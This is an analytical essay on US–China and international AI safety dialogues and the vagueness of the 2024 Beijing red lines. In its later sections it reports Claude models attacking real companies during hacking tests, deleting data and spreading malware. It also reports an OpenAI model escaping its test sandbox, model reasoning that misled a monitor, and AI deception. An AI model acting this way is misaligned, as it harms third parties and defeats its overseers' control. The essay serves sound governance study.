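The academies' caution is a good argument for inviting individuals rather than academy delegates. Joseph Rotblat could decide for himself to attend a conference, but the president of an academy had to consider its reputation and its other members. Delegates may also be less candid than people who represent only themselves, though Gottstein does not report that they were. In China, academy delegates would not be independent of the government either, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences has its own ties to the state.

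The Amaldi model has a clearer advantage in serving the public at home. Gottstein and Matz point out that in fields such as nuclear weapons almost all the experts work for the government, so a parliament may have nobody else to ask. The conferences keep independent scientists up to date so that they can question the government's experts at hearings and in the media. In Germany, at least, the proceedings also go to interested ministries and parliamentary committees, though Gottstein and Matz admit that the academies have not made enough effort to get this knowledge to the people who need it. AI has a similar shortage of independent experts, but many of the people who know most about frontier systems work for companies. Legislators would benefit from independent experts who can question them.

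**The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue** is closer to government than IDAIS and covers a more sensitive subject. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began it in October 2019 to discuss the use of AI in national security. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams met quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted IDAIS in Venice.

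The participants agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that weapons with AI should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with international law. They also began a glossary. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than looking for a definition that both sides could accept. Dong Ting, one of the Tsinghua participants, told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that the purpose was to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

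This method makes people less likely to assume that governments share a policy because they use the same word. It is also cautious, since the participants start from what their governments have already said in public. They may have little choice. *Topics for track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that unofficial talks could reveal military or dual-use capabilities that a government wants to keep secret. Former officials who know about such capabilities have to be especially careful, while a computer scientist at an IDAIS meeting can describe a new experiment on deception by AI systems without worrying about classified information.

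The Brookings participants know how governments work. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ryan Hass of Brookings, who discuss the dialogue in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), have both worked in the US government. Edelman says officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and depend on outsiders to do some of that thinking. He says these outsiders can explore an overlap between the two countries' policies while their governments keep "total deniability". He does not think an unofficial dialogue can ever claim better access than an official one, but says it may contribute better ideas.

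Good contacts and years of practice did not ensure that officials used what the two teams had learned. The teams had met nine times before the first official US-China talks on AI in May 2024, yet Hass calls those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The teams' dialogue continued when the governments stopped talking. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complains that the two governments went more than two years without another official meeting on AI.

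Private dialogues can still produce public documents. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a different dialogue, on the digital economy, in which former officials and other experts talk off the record and then publish recommendations. IDAIS also combines private talks with publication, but scientists are at its centre.

Singapore's government held the **International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety** in April 2025. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris that February, and Euronews (2025) reports that Singapore's government decided not to wait for the next summit, which was a year away. The exchange produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on making AI safe. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the consensus reflects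 the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including researchers and policymakers.

Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026 and published a new version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) explains that the organisers wanted governments and companies to invest enough in safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Having a government in charge helps with this, because governments and companies pay for most research. A host on fairly good terms with both the United States and China also avoids some of the suspicion that a meeting in either country would attract.

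The exchange is less independent than IDAIS, since one government convenes it and a national AI safety institute publishes the result. It is probably also less candid, because people tend to be careful in a group of 100 that includes policymakers. Neither problem matters much for a list of research topics, since a Chinese and an American scientist can both recommend better tests for dangerous capabilities without asking their governments to give anything up. An official host would find it harder to sponsor a ban on certain systems, because it might have to defend the ban to Washington and Beijing. IDAIS can take that risk more easily. Some people take part in both, including Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI safety institute and signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice.

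### Does unequal state control distort the talks?

The main worry about dialogues with China is that Chinese scientists cannot speak as freely as Western ones. Western scientists may describe their real doubts and hear only what Beijing permits in return. Chinese officials would then learn more from the exchange than American ones. A joint statement might also leave out whatever the Chinese government finds uncomfortable, and readers would have no way of knowing. The London signatories, for example, wrote about criminals and terrorists but not about hacking by states. They may have thought criminals and terrorists were the more urgent danger, or this may have been the only version everyone could sign.

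Gottstein and Matz see a similar problem in the expert bodies that advise on environmental treaties. Governments appoint the members, so they aren't necessarily expected to discuss an issue independently of their government's position. IDAIS participants are freer to do so, at least formally, because they attend as individuals.

The reply is that a dialogue without any connection to the state would be candid but useless. Edelman says the Brookings talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust, and compares them to Cold War talks between Americans and Soviets. State ties can also make a signature more informative. When two employees of a ministry's institute sign a statement saying that AI systems already try to undermine their developers' control, foreigners can infer that the ministry probably tolerates this view, which they could not infer from the signature of a professor with no official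 connections.

Which side is right depends on what a dialogue is trying to find out. State control distorts answers to technical questions the least. If a Chinese scientist reports that a certain test detects deception, researchers elsewhere can run the test, whoever employs him. A participant who knows Chinese officials is more useful for learning which inspections China might accept, even if he has to choose his words carefully. State control most distorts what outsiders can learn about how many Chinese researchers privately fear advanced AI, because the signature of someone at a state-linked institute could reflect the institute's position as much as the person's own.

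IDAIS can't do much about political control in China, but it could do more about its weak connection to Washington. CISAC's members kept their own government informed before and after they met the Soviet scientists. Guest and colleagues also warn that officials may think the participants are conducting foreign policy without permission, and keeping officials informed would help with that too. IDAIS could do this without letting them edit a statement or sit in on the discussions. American officials might still refuse to meet the scientists, or agree only if nobody announces the meeting.

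## What the 2024 red lines prohibit

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists presented to Chinese officials that March, contains five prohibitions of one or two sentences each, followed by several paragraphs on how to enforce them. The signatories define almost none of their terms, so whether an AI system breaks a rule can depend on how one reads a single adverb.

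The signatories begin by warning that unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe "within our lifetimes", through misuse or loss of control. They then appeal to Cold War coordination. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties even while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, which answers the objection that the United States and China are too suspicious of each other to agree on anything about a strategic technology. But the signatories don't say which part of that history they want to repeat.

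They call the red lines an "international coordination mechanism". The idea is presumably that if every country knows which systems nobody should build, each can hold back with less fear that a rival will gain by going ahead. For that to work, countries must be able to tell whether their rivals are holding back.

### The five prohibitions

The table paraphrases each red line closely and quotes the words that decide how far it reaches.

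| Red line | No AI system should... | What it forbids | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist | An ability | "explicit", "approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | take actions to increase its power and influence unduly | An action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | An effect on what people can do | "substantially", "design" |
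| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | be able to consistently make its designers or regulators misjudge whether it could or would cross another red line | An ability | "consistently", "designers or regulators" |

**Replication and improvement.** This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Including new systems matters because companies usually improve their AI by training a new model, not by having the old one rewrite itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. The Beijing signatories had a partial answer, since they included successors. The red line does not cover a weaker model that an AI system trains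 for a narrow job.

The prohibition on copying is less clear. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents at the company can now delegate hours of work to other agents. If those agents run on the same model, a literal reader might ask whether each one is a copy and whether somebody approved it. The signatories probably meant a system that installs itself on computers its owners don't control, but they did not write that.

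**Power seeking.** The word "unduly" has to separate dangerous cases from legitimate ones, such as an AI system that gains influence by managing a fund or buying computing time for its owner. The signatories don't say who decides what counts as undue, or whether power has to be the system's goal or can be a means to something else. Researchers who worry about power seeking mostly expect AI systems to seek it as a means, because money and access help with almost any task.

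**Weapons.** The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes a ban on systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction, but the red line's word "design" is narrower. It leaves out production, which might be the only help a group with a published design needs. The reference to the two conventions closes most of this gap for biological and chemical weapons, since those treaties also ban production, but the text has no equivalent provision for nuclear weapons. The wording also leaves unclear whether the AI system or the people it assists must not violate the conventions. It makes more sense to read it as referring to the people, as the conventions bind states.

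The signatories gave no baseline for "substantially", specifying neither a user nor a point of comparison. A model may help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist hardly at all, and the result also depends on whether the model is compared with a search engine, a textbook or an older model.

**Cyberattacks.** The signatories limited this ban to attacks that an AI system carries out autonomously. A system that makes a criminal gang ten times more productive would not cross this line as long as the criminals do part of the work, although it might well do more damage than a system acting alone. Participants in the 2026 London dialogue were worried about this kind of misuse.

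**Deception.** This clause protects the other four. It doesn't cover lies to users, or lies to designers about anything except the red lines. A system can violate it without intending to deceive, as long as it can "cause" a misunderstanding. This red line is the hardest of the five to test, because a system that could consistently mislead its testers would usually pass.

### Abilities and actions

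The organisers' announcement describes all five red lines as a ban on developing systems that "can" do these things. That is wrong for power seeking, where the signatories prohibited the actions but not the development of systems capable of them.

A ban on an ability lets a regulator intervene before anybody has come to harm, because testers can check whether a model has the ability by giving it a difficult task in a closed environment. If the rule covers only actions, the regulator has to wait for a violation, which is risky with a system that might escape human control, or predict one from the system's behaviour in tests.

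The drawback of an ability ban is that it covers well-behaved systems as well as dangerous ones. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers needs largely the same skills whether it is used to fix them or exploit them, so a strict ban on the ability to attack would also remove some of the best defensive tools. Developers who made a capable model much less likely to do harm would still violate the ban.

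A model may also be able to break into a network when the version that customers use has filters that block the attempt. Whether that version breaches the rule that "no AI system should be able to" do this depends on whether the filters count as part of the system. In their section on governance, the signatories want to keep systems that are "developed or deployed" from breaching the lines, so an unfiltered model that exists only inside a laboratory seems to count.

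Each of the five red lines has an AI system as its subject and leaves out the people who could obey or break it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, based at two research institutes in Beijing, argue for red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the "related AI actors". The Beijing statement covers these people only in its second half.

### How the signatories want to enforce the lines

They first call on governments to "immediately" require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see the most advanced AI systems in their territory and give them the means to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. National regulators would then adopt requirements that match those of other countries.

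The strongest pressure would come from trade. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. A country with lax rules could lose foreign customers for its AI, although this works only if the largest markets agree to exclude it. In the longer term, the signatories want multilateral institutions that can enforce the red lines and share the benefits of AI widely.

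The red lines put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross them. The signatories mention rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as evidence. Only experiments are realistic for current language models, because nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave in every situation. An experiment can show that a model has an ability, but failure to find one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

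The signatories also want more "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and automated tests under human oversight, so that testing keeps up with the technology. They propose conferences, workshops and exchanges of visiting researchers to support the research. They repeat the request from Ditchley Park that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, and address it to government funders as well as developers.

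The signatories say that researchers should develop methods to "operationalize" the red lines, or make them measurable, before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross them. Two cases from 2026 suggest that this work is late.

### The cyberattack line and the Claude incidents

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents involving four models and seven test runs. In each test, the model had to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online.

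The outcomes differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
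- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The attacks were autonomous in the ordinary sense. In each run a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no person sent it further instructions or chose the real victims. People had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. But it makes more sense to judge autonomy by who carried out the attack than by who thought of it. If "autonomously" required a model to think of the attack itself, a criminal could order an AI system to rob a bank and leave it running overnight without crossing the red line.

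The harm is harder to classify. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account, from July, describes access to several hundred rows of a real company's data as the most serious impact Anthropic had found. The malicious software was available for about an hour. Anthropic gives no figure for financial losses in either account, and the victims it had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. When Anthropic calls the incidents serious, it is referring largely to how the models behaved. On what is publicly known, the losses were probably not serious in the sense of the red line, unless unauthorised access to people's data counts as "equivalent harm".

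However, the line forbids the ability to cause serious losses, whether or not any occur, and it is difficult to argue that these models lacked that ability. A system that can get into a company unaided and delete its records will do a lot of damage if the records are important and not backed up. The best counterargument is that, according to the July account, the models used only basic techniques, so a well-defended organisation might have kept them out. But many organisations are not well defended. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

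So the same events probably don't cross the line if it forbids harmful acts, but probably do if it forbids the ability to commit them. The models ran without the protections that Anthropic adds to its released products, and the company found that one of these, the set of filters on Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If only released products counted, Anthropic could argue that it had complied. But the phrase "developed or deployed" suggests that unreleased models count too, and so does common sense, since the break-ins happened before those protections were in place.

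Anthropic's later experiments show that a ban on abilities can miss improvements in behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, whereas the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models were presumably no less able to do it, so a regulator who looked only at ability would miss this real but inadequate improvement. The result is also uncertain, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

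The incidents also bear on the red lines on power seeking and deception. Mythos 5 tried to get money and accounts that it needed for its task, which could count as power seeking if seeking power as a means to another goal is enough. The deception line is relevant because of what Anthropic later concluded about the reasoning that the models wrote down as they worked. In July the company relied heavily on that reasoning when it reported that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Mythos 5's written reasoning would also have persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that no real harm was taking place.

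For several weeks, then, a model's own words contributed to its designers' misjudgement of how it was likely to behave. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, but the Beijing clause doesn't require one. Mythos 5 probably doesn't cross the line, because the clause applies only to systems that "consistently" cause such misjudgements, and Anthropic used other methods and corrected its mistake.

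### The self-improvement line and AI that writes code

AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers direct and review this work instead of typing it. They ship about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, although Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

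METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how this affects the pace of progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

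The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark calculation gives 1.9, but other analyses give from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

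By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its model of that name. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

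These statements sound contradictory, perhaps partly because "recursive self-improvement" is used in different senses. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could develop its own successor fully on its own, and writes that "we are not there yet". In the looser sense, recursive self-improvement is already routine at both companies. The Beijing signatories avoided the term and asked whether a person had explicitly approved the improvement and helped with it.

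In practice, neither company seems to have crossed the line, since people at both still steer the work. 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said Google would not give up human supervision completely, because it wants to prevent AI that is far more capable than people from getting out of control.

But this line, too, forbids an ability. To apply it strictly, a regulator would have to know what the models would do without engineers if they had enough computing power. They might make slow progress, or get stuck on something an engineer would fix in an hour. Neither METR's estimate nor Google's finding shows what would happen, because both describe people and AI working together. METR's figure also measures speed, which the red line doesn't limit. A laboratory could go ten times faster without crossing the line if people approved and assisted with every new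 model, while a slow system that improved itself unattended would cross it.

The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, people must provide both, so a laboratory would cross the line if a manager approved a training run and AI did all the rest. On a lenient reading, the laboratory would cross it only if people provided neither, so the manager's approval would be enough. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, when people had to do much of the work, but it will matter a great deal if AI takes over more of the research and people keep only the final decision.

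The signatories don't say whether a person has to approve each change to the code, each training run or only the release of a finished model. An engineer who reviews thousands of lines of AI-written code in an afternoon can give explicit approval, but may not understand the code. The specialists at Pugwash's Rome workshop saw the same problem with a leader who has a few minutes to confirm a machine's advice about a nuclear launch.

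Anthropic's safety policy contains a more measurable threshold, which Ajeya Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently" do so. A few days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

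There was a similar disagreement about earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A numerical threshold doesn't settle such disputes, but it gives the two sides something definite to disagree about, which the Beijing wording does not.

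### Why a nuclear test is easier to detect

The signatories' appeal to the Cold War invites a comparison with the ban on nuclear tests, which Pugwash scientists discussed for years. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect without the testing country's cooperation. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material across borders, and an underground test shakes the earth enough for instruments in other countries to record it.

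Small underground explosions can be mistaken for earthquakes, which fed the dispute over inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. A 1974 treaty between the two countries allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, and they then disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from a distance. But both sides agreed on what counted as an explosion, and better instruments could narrow their disagreement about size.

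An AI system can gain a dangerous ability without any outward sign. The Claude incidents involved actual attacks on outside systems, yet the victims Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing. Anthropic itself missed one incident from January 2026 when it searched about 141,000 test records in July, and found it only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, which no foreign government could have done from outside.

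Progress inside a laboratory is also hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include models the company has not released. METR saw those data only because Anthropic gave it access, and METR says the company then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

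That reason would apply even more strongly between the United States and China. A seismometer can detect a rival's bomb test without revealing how to build the bomb, but an inspector who learns why a laboratory is speeding up may learn how to do the same. The Beijing signatories' proposal to register large training runs comes closest to something outsiders could count, since such runs need big data centres, but registration would not show what the finished model can do.

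### Are vague red lines worth having?

A sceptic could say that the Beijing statement prohibits very little, because any developer can maintain that its model's influence is not undue, its help to weapon makers not substantial and the damage from its mistakes not serious. The chief executive of Zhipu AI could sign the statement without knowing whether it would ever require him to stop anything. Vague lines may even do harm, because the public may believe that a limit exists, and if a system crosses it without anyone being sure it did, later violations become easier to excuse. Futurism called a later IDAIS statement, apparently the one from Venice, "relatively vague" about the risks themselves.

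In their defence, the signatories called their list "non-exhaustive", promised to build on it at later meetings, and asked for research to make the lines measurable. On this view, the first step was to find out whether scientists from China and the West feared the same things. Silicon UK reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, described "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. If the participants had insisted on a figure for serious losses, they might have spent both days on it and gone home without a text. Some cases would also be clear without a definition of "substantially", such as a model giving an untrained person a working design for a new pathogen.

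This is a good defence of the statement as a first draft, but it weakens with each year that the draft goes unrevised. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting six months later, asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, but it left the definitions unchanged. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to a wider public in 2025. Meanwhile, cases arose that the definitions should have settled.

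Some of the repairs would be fairly easy. The signatories could state whether a person must only approve the development of each new model or also take part in it. For cyberattacks, they could specify a sum of money and require every developer to test its models, without safeguards, against a standard set of simulated companies with defences of a known quality. It would be harder to agree on "unduly", because that depends on how much power people are willing to give AI systems, which testing can't determine.

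## How the other statements propose to prevent catastrophe

The Beijing signatories listed what AI systems must never do but said less about how to stop them. The other four statements propose more mechanisms. At Ditchley Park, the scientists asked for registration and a way to shut systems down. In Venice, they asked developers for a reasoned argument that a system is safe. In Shanghai, they wanted systems that are safe by construction, and in London they addressed how to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists.

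### Ditchley Park: registration and shutdown

In October 2023 the signatories first addressed governments' lack of information about AI. They wanted anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability to register it, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI accidents.

Independent auditors would check how safe a developer's models were and how well it protected its information. According to the text CHAI published, developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are especially useful because a wrong one would show the regulator that the developer doesn't understand its model, even if the unexpected behavior is harmless.

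The signatories left the choice of red lines to later meetings, but they said what should happen when a system crosses one. Its operators would have to terminate it and every copy immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure this remained possible. This rule could work for a system that runs only in its developer's data centres, but not for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody could find all the copies. A strict version would therefore probably stop developers from publishing their most capable models, though the signatories did not draw this conclusion.

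They also wanted developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the lines. Stuart Russell said more bluntly that developers who failed to show this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Chinese version is clearer than the English one because it adds that developers must do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is in effect a proposal for licensing.

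The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The signatories did not explain why they chose a third or what counts as safety research, so a company could come closer to the target by relabelling work it would have done anyway, such as stopping its chatbot from insulting customers.

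### Venice: a safety case before release

The participants in Venice in September 2024 did not agree on when very advanced AI would arrive. They wrote that experts expected it in the coming decades and that many thought it was imminent. They therefore asked states to prepare for an emergency whatever the timetable, and to create an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together.

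The body would begin by ensuring that every member adopted a few basic measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", which are presumably warning signs that set off an agreed response. Experts and authorities would add plans for handling incidents and a system for reporting them. Later the body could set standards and check whether countries enforced them, with access to markets as the reward, an idea the scientists had already proposed in Beijing. Governments may find it easier to join a body that starts with modest powers, but they could also choose never to expand those powers.

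The second proposal, a "safety assurance framework", is the most detailed mechanism in any of the statements. Gardels printed it in full, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer tests a new model against early-warning thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability at which the model may be close to a red line or across it.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer writes a safety case, an argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely.
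3. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. For models above the thresholds, a state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
4. After release, the developer or the authorities keep monitoring the model. Automatic checks confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone uses it in a setting the case did not cover.

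The last step would have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude's hacking skills on machines it assumed were offline. An automatic check of that assumption could have stopped the tests before the models broke into real companies' systems.

The signatories wanted a safety case because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A test shows how the model behaved in the situations that were tried, while a safety case has to explain why it will also behave well in the others. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write such arguments. But an engineer making the case for a bridge can rely on a well-tested theory of how steel and concrete behave, and there is no comparable theory of large language models. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. Regulators who enforced the requirement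 strictly would probably have had to block the most capable models, but if they enforced it loosely, developers could have submitted a thick file of test results and called it a safety case.

Early-warning thresholds had been proposed before. The signatories said they were building on companies' voluntary policies, and two months earlier Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had proposed yellow warning lines before the red ones. His laboratory later wrote a risk framework with help from Concordia AI, which reports that the framework has red lines and early-warning indicators for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. The laboratory checked 18 large models against these red lines and indicators.

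In Venice the scientists kept the target of a third of AI research and development spending, but proposed that states, philanthropists and companies pay into independent global funds for research on safety and verification. These funds would "eventually" grow to that size. This makes it harder for a company to relabel product work as safety research, since it cannot count its own work as a contribution to an independent fund. But companies would also be paying for research they don't control, which they are less likely to do voluntarily.

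The Venice text also makes a smaller suggestion, that states could give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. An engineer who thought a safety case was misleading would then have a professional reason to object. None of the other statements seems to include this proposal.

### Shanghai: models that deceive

In July 2025 the scientists wrote that some AI systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. "Propensity" is the stronger claim, because it means that a model tends to do this, not just that it can. According to IDAIS, the signatories supported it with several examples and case studies.

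*AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025), a Chinese news report on the meeting, summarises their argument that, because existing systems have deceived their developers, systems more intelligent than people may one day escape human control or fall into the wrong hands. This assumes that models will still tend to deceive as they improve. Developers might be able to train the tendency away, in which case today's examples would be weak evidence about later systems. But a more capable model would also be better at hiding deception, so researchers who found fewer examples could not be sure that there was less of it.

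Deception is also a problem for the Venice framework. A model that detects a test can behave well until its release, and a safety case that relies on the test will then be wrong. The Shanghai signatories wanted developers to test models before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. They also asked for third-party assessments, mandatory risk disclosure and a way to switch a model off at any time, according to the Chinese news portal NetEase.

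They also called for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines concern abilities. To verify that a rival country was respecting such a line, someone would have to know what AI systems were doing inside its data centres. Future red lines should be verifiable, and research is needed to find out which ones can be.

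The third request was for "safe-by-design" systems, which developers make safe from the start instead of adding protection to a finished model. This is in principle the best answer to deception, because it depends less on detecting a deceptive model, but the research is at an early stage. At the World AI Conference that month, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a project to mathematically verify code written by AI agents. Such a proof could show that a program meets its specification, but not why the agent wrote it or what else the agent might do.

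### London: a forecast and a system of delays

The London statement of April 2026 contains the only forecast in the series with a short deadline. The signatories wrote that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. In their view, AI both lowers the skill a person needs to cause harm and raises the amount of harm that person can cause. They pointed out that frontier AI systems could already do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

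The forecast covers the year to April 2027, and it may be hard to say afterwards whether it was right, because the signatories did not define minimal capacity or list the capabilities they had in mind. One amateur with a tool that only intelligence agencies used to have might be enough to confirm it, while a sceptic could insist on a blackout in a large city. The English and Chinese versions that Tsinghua AIR published also differ in how likely they make the damage sound. The English describes some damage as "likely", while the Chinese describes it as hard to avoid. Later, the English describes significant damage in the coming year as "likely", but the Chinese can be read as saying only that it might happen.

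The main remedy for cyberattacks is to delay the release of dangerous models, if necessary, so that defenders can prepare. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds for hacking ability, and developers would have to test any model that reached one before releasing it. During the delay, they would give trusted defenders early access to the model so that they could fix the weaknesses it found. After release, developers would verify the identity of people who wanted to use the most dangerous abilities, and watch for misuse.

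This works only if defenders can make repairs faster than other developers catch up. A browser company can release a fix within days, but a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment may not be able to install one at all. So the signatories also asked governments to invest in replacing old systems and rewriting software in programming languages that rule out common errors.

They wanted a "legal compact" to set the thresholds and delays because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They did not say whether this meant a treaty, national laws or contracts between governments and companies. This matters because a contract between the US government and an American company would not delay a Chinese model.

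Open-weight models need separate treatment because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can run the model on their own computers and modify it. The developer cannot take it back, check who is using it or stop people from removing its safeguards. A delay before release matters more for these models because it is the last chance to find a problem. For biology, the signatories also suggested filtering the training data so that the model never learns the most dangerous material. They called this one of the few available measures and acknowledged that it would only slow the spread of such knowledge. Because someone with the right data could retrain the model, they asked governments to protect the most worrying pathogen datasets.

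The signatories thought the biological danger was a little further off. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. By mid-2025 these systems could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work. Making a pathogen requires every step, so this evidence supports the signatories' warning about the near future better than it would support a claim that amateurs can already make one.

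The signatories asked governments to coordinate at once on screening orders for DNA and other genetic material. Some laboratories make genetic sequences to order, and screening checks whether an order could be used to build something dangerous. It can work whichever AI system helped the customer, so it also protects against misuse of open-weight models without safeguards. The signatories wanted screening to be mandatory and comprehensive, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another in a country without the rule. Screening will be less reliable if AI designs a pathogen unlike any known one, a possibility the signatories raised.

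### From loss of control to misuse

At Ditchley Park the scientists treated misuse as the nearer danger and loss of control as the later one. They warned about both in Beijing and Venice, and concentrated on loss of control in Shanghai. In London they wrote almost entirely about misuse. They mentioned loss of control once, near the end, saying that the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning about it and other risks.

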